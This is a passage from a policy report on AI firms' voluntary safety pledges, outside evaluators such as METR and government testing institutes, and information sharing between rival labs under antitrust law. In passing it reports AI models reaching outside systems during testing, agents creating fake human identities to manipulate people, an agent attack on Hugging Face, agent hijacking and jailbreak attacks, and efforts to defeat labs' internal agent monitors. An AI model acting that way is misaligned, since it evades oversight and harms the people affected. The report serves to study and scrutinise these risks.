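The companies said they intended to keep their 2023 promises until regulation covered the same issues. Lawyers call such promises soft law, and the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns against letting soft law replace binding law indefinitely. Nobody set up a way to monitor the promises, and the administration that collected them left office in January 2025.

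In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned 30 excerpts from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each. Two researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The whole team discussed the rest, and many of the disagreements came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

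A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. A zero could mean that the company had broken its promise or that it had kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of the eight, required companies to publish such information, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

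The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, and eleven companies earned none. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models. But a company can disclose that it has an insider-risk programme without revealing anything that would help someone steal its weights.

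The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where companies averaged 34% and half scored zero. This is harder to excuse, because a company that offered rewards would have every reason to publicise them to attract reports.

The highest score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, overstates how well companies kept this pledge, because many received the points automatically for making no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

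Some of the promises were too vague to score confidently. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. Another team could reasonably have withheld the point.

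It is also unclear how much the pledge changed what companies did. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. That seems likely, so a high score may show that a company was fairly careful before it signed. The study has no baseline from before July 2023 to test this. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

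### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, so the pledge reached well beyond the large American labs.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

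The promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had kept it. METR, which keeps a list of these frameworks, counted twelve soon after the deadline. The list included all the leading American developers, but eight signatories were missing, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. Those eight clearly broke the pledge, although most of them were some way behind the frontier.

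xAI was a more awkward case. It published a draft in time, but the draft applied to future models and not to those it already had. It said it would finish the framework within three months and then missed that date too, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. The final version appeared in August 2025.

Companies had published twelve frameworks, but the contents were weak. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored them from 8% to 35% against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear statement of the capability level at which the company would pause development, although the signatories had promised in Seoul to stop in extreme cases.

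The promise in the Seoul text is hard to break because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Anthropic could therefore remove its pause commitment in 2026 without obviously breaching the text.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation of a broken pledge is that Google was late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google released the model without one on 25 March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model yet. Within days, anyone could use it free of charge.

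Google explained at the time that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and critics called it thin. A fuller version followed at the end of the month.

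In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release.

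In its 2023 commitments, Google promised to publish a report on every significant new model they covered, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. Gemini 2.5 Pro surely counted as significant, but the commitments set no deadline for the report. In Seoul, Google promised to be transparent about how it assessed risks, again with no deadline. It also promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all". Google's conduct was compatible with a literal reading of these promises.

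Calling the release experimental is a much weaker defence. People consult safety documentation to decide whether a model is safe to use, and they were already using this one. If a company can postpone its report by calling a widely available product experimental, the promise to report means little. A company can also avoid reporting by saying that a model is not a frontier model, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025.

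The critics were right that Google had fallen short of the purpose of its pledges, though Google could fairly argue that it had kept to their wording. A promise to publish on or before the day of release would have prevented the dispute.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms are headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is shorter than either earlier pledge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that chief executives signed for most of the six companies, including Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 pledge, did not sign.

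Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four levels of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
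3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This closely resembles the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. It improves on the 2023 text in one respect, because an outsider can find out far more easily whether a board committee exists than whether a company has "empowered" its safety staff.

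The accord lacks the details that would make its audits meaningful. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names no auditors. It also doesn't appear to set a deadline, define a frontier model, or specify what auditors must examine, who chooses them, or whether the public sees the findings. The independence of a board committee also varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

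The promise about hacking is the accord's most concrete because it covers what models do, not only how companies organise themselves. Some signatories had recently failed to meet it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing. A repeat would be a visible failure if the company or its victim reported it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump told reporters he preferred self-policing because the models are so complex that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That complexity would also make the work hard for the external auditors in the accord's third level, and if they can still do it, complexity is a poor reason to keep government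 inspectors away.

The signatories and the administration disagree about whether more should follow. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it more as a finished achievement, Basu reported. Outside opinion divided along similar lines. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step, though one that left questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

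The government's next steps did little to fill these gaps. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The force could in principle press the companies for progress, but the accord doesn't assign that job to any body. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 10 November, governments agreed that no state or company could manage all the risks alone. The declaration states a shared purpose but doesn't show whether companies have kept their pledges, for example whether Meta has hired an auditor.

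### Vague promises and broken ones

It is often hard to tell whether a company broke a pledge or the pledge was too vague to break. The table sorts the main examples by how precise each pledge was.

| Promise | How precise it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | A public document with a deadline | About twelve of 20 signatories published one, including xAI's draft |
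| Report on significant new models (2023) | A public document with no deadline | Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after release |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Specific measures, with no duty to show them | Eleven of 16 companies published no sufficient evidence |
| Empower safety teams and protect children (2023) | No clear measure or standard | Nobody can say with confidence who complied |
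| Stop if risks are intolerable (Seoul) | A clear action, but each company sets the trigger | Few frameworks state clearly when development would pause |
| Appoint an external auditor (2026) | A clear action with no apparent deadline | No company can be late |

Only the first row contains promises that companies plainly failed to keep. The third probably includes others, but public documents cannot show whether a company had weak security or just disclosed little about it.

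### What a broken pledge costs

Supporters of pledges rely on reputation to enforce them. They expect a company that breaks its word to lose the trust of customers, staff, investors or officials, and they expect the fear of that loss to make companies keep their pledges. This works only if someone notices the breach and people who matter to the company care about it.

Outsiders noticed the missing frameworks and the late model card because they knew which documents to look for. Still, the consequences look minor. Google faced bad press and a critical letter, but there is little sign that it lost business. It did publish more about Gemini 2.5 Pro after people complained, and it produced a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Concern for its reputation may have contributed, but by then the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had also taken effect,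 so reputation can't be the only explanation.

xAI's experience is more discouraging. It missed its own deadline for a final framework, and sixteen months later its owner was at the White House signing a new safety pledge. A government that wants every major developer in the photograph has little reason to turn one away over an old promise, and the companies know this. Reputation probably has most force at companies that recruit staff and win customers by being careful, which are also the companies that need the least pressure.

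Secrecy removes even this weak pressure. In August 2026 the White House and several developers reviewed a voluntary framework for testing new models, but the White House refused to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text. The government may have sound security reasons to withhold parts of it, such as details of tests for biological weapons. But the public can't hold companies to terms it has never seen, so only the government would know if a developer stopped co-operating.

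The law can sometimes penalize a company for breaking a pledge that carries no penalty of its own. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that claims to have independent audits when it has none. It would be much harder to make a case over a promise to empower a safety team. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

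## Checks by outside evaluators, auditors and government testers

The White House accord calls for external auditors but doesn't specify what they would examine. Outsiders can check few safety promises just by reading what companies publish. Verification means someone other than the developer gathers enough evidence to judge whether its claim is true. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, do much of this work. A US government institute and a British one also test models.

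### Testing, auditing and reviewing

People use "audit" for three different jobs, so a company that has paid for one can easily sound as if it has had all three done.

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way before their release, according to METR's *Updates*. A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a model's failure on a test is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or better tools might bring out an ability the tester missed.

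Auditing compares what a company did with what its own rules required, so a company with weak rules can pass easily. An auditor might ask whether the company ran its tests on time and whether the right people approved the release. Anthropic pays for an outside audit of its procedures roughly once a year.

A reviewer of a risk report checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and might not run any new tests. A review can find that a company reached the right conclusion by a bad argument. This matters because the same argument may lead to the wrong conclusion about the next model.

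All three jobs need a claim that is precise enough to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise and high-level to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a company may have trained its models to do well on the existing tests. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and produce new evidence, as scientists do. That seems right for loss of control, but some promises are much simpler. An auditor with access to the usage logs could check in an afternoon whether Anthropic kept its promise not to use a new model for AI research in its first 14 days.

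### How much an outsider can see

What an outsider can confirm depends mostly on access. The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What an outsider can confirm | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, or weights that anyone can download | What the released model does, and whether its safeguards resist particular attacks | Models that the company uses only internally |
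| A model before release, sometimes with its safeguards removed | Whether the model has certain dangerous abilities, before customers can use them | Whether the company acts on the results |
| The model's written reasoning | Some of why the model acted as it did, such as whether it suspected a test | Anything that the model did not write down |
| Internal documents and interviews with staff | Whether the evidence supports a risk report | Documents that the company did not hand over |
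| Continuing, employee-like access | Whether daily practice matches written policy | Whatever staff or managers keep from the evaluator |

Several developers have gone well beyond what the first two rows describe. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies used internally. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents.

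Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal safeguards can find problems that no test of its products would reveal. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reported that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

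Still more access allowed METR to study why Anthropic's models were improving so quickly. METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

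Someone outside Anthropic could have made a rough version of that estimate from the scores of its released models. The internal data were more useful for identifying what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

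Deep access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets becomes worth attacking. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

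### A risk report under review

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but criticized much of the argument.

Anthropic's models had reached the maximum score on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability available was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

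Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people who had given the reassuring answer. It reported that the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

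METR also thought the survey's questions covered the wrong danger, or at least too little of it, because AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research. For example, AI might carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research.

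METR sent Anthropic a list of its objections on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. One review judged the report as it stood. The other allowed for METR's expectation that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Those corrections made the account of the survey more accurate but did not improve the survey itself, and METR's more serious objections appeared in both reviews. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

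The review of Anthropic's August report revealed a difference between what the company told the public and what it told METR, which only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but Anthropic's threshold was set at two, and readers would have thought the company was further from it than it was.

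### Evaluators inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's early risk reports were separate projects, each with its own set of documents. An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access, so it can follow a model through training instead of judging it at the end. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

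On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

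METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio as an evaluator and disclosed early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

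No comparable arrangement at another lab is as well documented. In October, OpenAI gave outsiders three weeks of access to test one monitoring system. The White House accord promises an external auditor or evaluator but doesn't promise to embed one inside a lab. In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal law, so he evidently doesn't expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

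Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that METR has no such authority and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. The objection is correct, so the comparison is misleading as a description of the current arrangement. The arrangement can still be useful, because an evaluator with no power to give orders can find things out and publish them.

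The history of banking also suggests that legal authority would not be enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that they deferred too readily to the banks. One interviewee had seen this deference develop within three weeks of starting the job. Evaluators embedded at an AI lab will face the same pressure to defer, because they share an office with the people they assess and depend on them for explanations.

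### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

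Both institutes work by agreement with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

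The most useful published results concern security flaws. In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were harmless because of other protections. CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

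The British institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models from various developers and had found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But jailbreaks were taking more effort to find. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

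In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, and did so in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows what Mythos could do to a weakly protected system but is weaker evidence of what it could do to a well-guarded one. The test still gave governments independent evidence of the model's abilities, which they would otherwise have had to learn about from Anthropic.

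Testers need the developer's permission unless a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had signed no agreement with it. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

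The British institute is much better funded than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, while Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand CAISI in the 2026 financial year. Both bodies can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack.

Neither institute can block a release. The US government has stronger tools, such as export controls, but CAISI doesn't control them. Its influence depends on developers being willing to fix the problems it finds. This works well for a flaw that OpenAI can repair in a day, but would probably work less well if the remedy were to withhold a product.

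Techdirt reported that during one of the British institute's cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Government testers therefore need the same containment they would expect of a lab.

### Four tests of independence

An outside checker is useful only if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion and tell people about it. That depends largely on who picks and pays the checker, who controls publication, and how much time the checker gets.

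Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic acknowledges that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but argues that neither source exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it could lose far more than an evaluation contract if it fell out with Anthropic. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but rules limit what other business an auditor may do with a client, and no similar rules yet apply to this arrangement.

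METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments and had raised about $71 million in commitments from others in the six months to August 2026, but it does accept free use of the labs' models. Gyges objects that this free use is worth a great deal of money. Gyges also objects that $10 million of METR's recent funding came through a RAND programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof. METR's dependence on access seems more serious than its dependence on grants, because it could replace a grant but would have no other way to examine Anthropic from the inside if the company withdrew its access.

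The developers also choose their evaluators, so a lab could look for a friendly one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over reviewers, which helps a little, although the Trust is part of the company's own governance. Some developers have tested one another's models, but rivals have commercial interests of their own. Another proposal is to have an industry body accredit auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of these people know each other, so hiring a different evaluator would not entirely remove the problem.

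METR has criticised the companies that gave it access. Besides reviewing Anthropic, it published an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review showed what Anthropic would do if METR judged a risk unacceptable.

On paper, METR now has more freedom to publish its reviews. When it reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

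The acceleration study began two months before Anthropic announced those terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable worry about a study of how to make AI progress faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to take its judgement largely on trust.

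In an earlier, easier case, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's risk report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It thought that publishing any of the redacted material would have had some downside for the company without much improving public understanding of the risk. Cotra argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, partly because when evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, which gives labs more reason to hire the lenient one. Published evidence also lets other labs copy safeguards that work.

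Time may be the hardest of the four to fix. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. When a review takes two months, the developer will often have a better model by the time it is published.

More staff would help outside evaluators. Gyges puts METR's workforce at about 35, compared with thousands at Anthropic. A statement quoted in Häggström's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR's new funding and Accenture's promised investment should ease the shortage, but training evaluators takes time, and they can't start work until a developer gives them access.

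## Information sharing between rival labs and the limits set by antitrust law

There are few outside evaluators, and most of the other people who know how to find flaws in frontier models work for competing labs. A jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others, because the labs train their models in similar ways. If the lab that discovers it warns its rivals, they can fix the flaw before an attacker exploits it. Otherwise, each lab has to find the flaw for itself, and attackers can use the jailbreak against any lab that hasn't found it yet.

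Sharing information can hurt the lab that does it. A description of a flaw can reveal how a safeguard works or what an unreleased model can do, and news of the weakness may reach customers. The lab also gives away findings that it paid its own staff to produce, so each lab has a reason to share less than it receives. Sharing also carries legal risk, because agreements between rivals can draw scrutiny under competition law.

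### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, its members do not include SpaceXAI (formerly Musk's xAI) or any startup or smaller company. The Forum's mandate is to set up secure ways of sharing safety information, develop best practices for the industry, and advance the science of AI safety.

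In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement on what they could tell one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they operate.
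- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

Capabilities are probably the hardest of these to share, because competitors also learn how good a model is from a warning that it can do something dangerous. The Forum spent the year before the agreement working out its scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It also practised on material already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies heard about them.

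The Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, said that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions that might come from a legitimate biologist or from somebody building a weapon. It planned to try sharing information with frontier companies that were not members.

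Outsiders cannot confirm much of this. The Forum did not publish how many reports members had exchanged, which companies had supplied them, or whether anyone had fixed a flaw as a result. One member could have contributed nearly all of the reports. The Forum has a good reason to keep jailbreaks that still work secret, but it could publish the number of reports, the number of contributing companies and how long fixes typically take without helping an attacker.

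### Sharing information about copying

City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Forum in 2026 to share information about rivals that were copying their models. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a lab sends another lab's model a very large number of questions, often through accounts that hide who is asking, and trains its own model on the answers. This gives its model similar abilities at a fraction of the cost.

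Each American lab sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. If the labs compared network addresses, behaviour patterns and coded versions of prompts, they could recognise a single campaign spread across several of their services.

The safety argument for stopping distillation is that a copy acquires the original's abilities but does not reliably acquire its safeguards. Chinese labs often release the copies as open-weight models, which users can retrain to remove any remaining refusals. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between closed and open-weight models in cyber abilities had narrowed less, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison isolates the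 effect of distillation, since Chinese labs also do their own capable research.

The labs also have a simpler, commercial reason to share information about copying. Cheap copies take customers, and City AM notes that companies such as Airbnb and Pinterest had already tried Chinese models, partly to save money. This reason alone would be enough to motivate sharing, since the American labs would want to stop a Chinese lab from copying their models even if the copies kept every safeguard. Their co-operation here is therefore weak evidence that they would share something that costs them money, such as an embarrassing flaw in a new product.

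Even with both motives, the labs have cooperated little against distillation. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In October 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write federal guidance on these attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance might help each lab defend itself, but it wouldn't settle what antitrust law lets the labs do together.

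### The 2025 cross-tests

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond sharing information and briefly gave each other access to their models for safety testing. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, described the effort as a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. Each lab ran its own tests on models the other had already released, with some of the external safeguards switched off. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both labs published their results that August.

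OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy. Its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered far more questions but also made up more answers. Claude followed an operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini against some jailbreaks. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. It judged o3 to be about as well aligned as its own models, or better.

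To the exercise's credit, some of these findings were unflattering to the lab that published them. But the tests came after release, so they could not have delayed either company's product, and each lab had developed its tests mainly on its own models. The relationship was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for more tests of this kind, but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round.

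### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between separate parties, so a lab that decides by itself to hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, doesn't violate it.

Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts have long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

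Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much they produce. Courts have seen enough of these agreements to presume that they hurt buyers.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, for example a better product that none of them could have made alone. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

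An agreement to delay AI models closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If four factories that each make 100 units agree to make only 80 each, buyers compete for fewer units and the price rises. Subscribers are similarly worse off if four labs agree to hold back their next models for six months, because they pay the same price for a weaker product than they would have had under competition.

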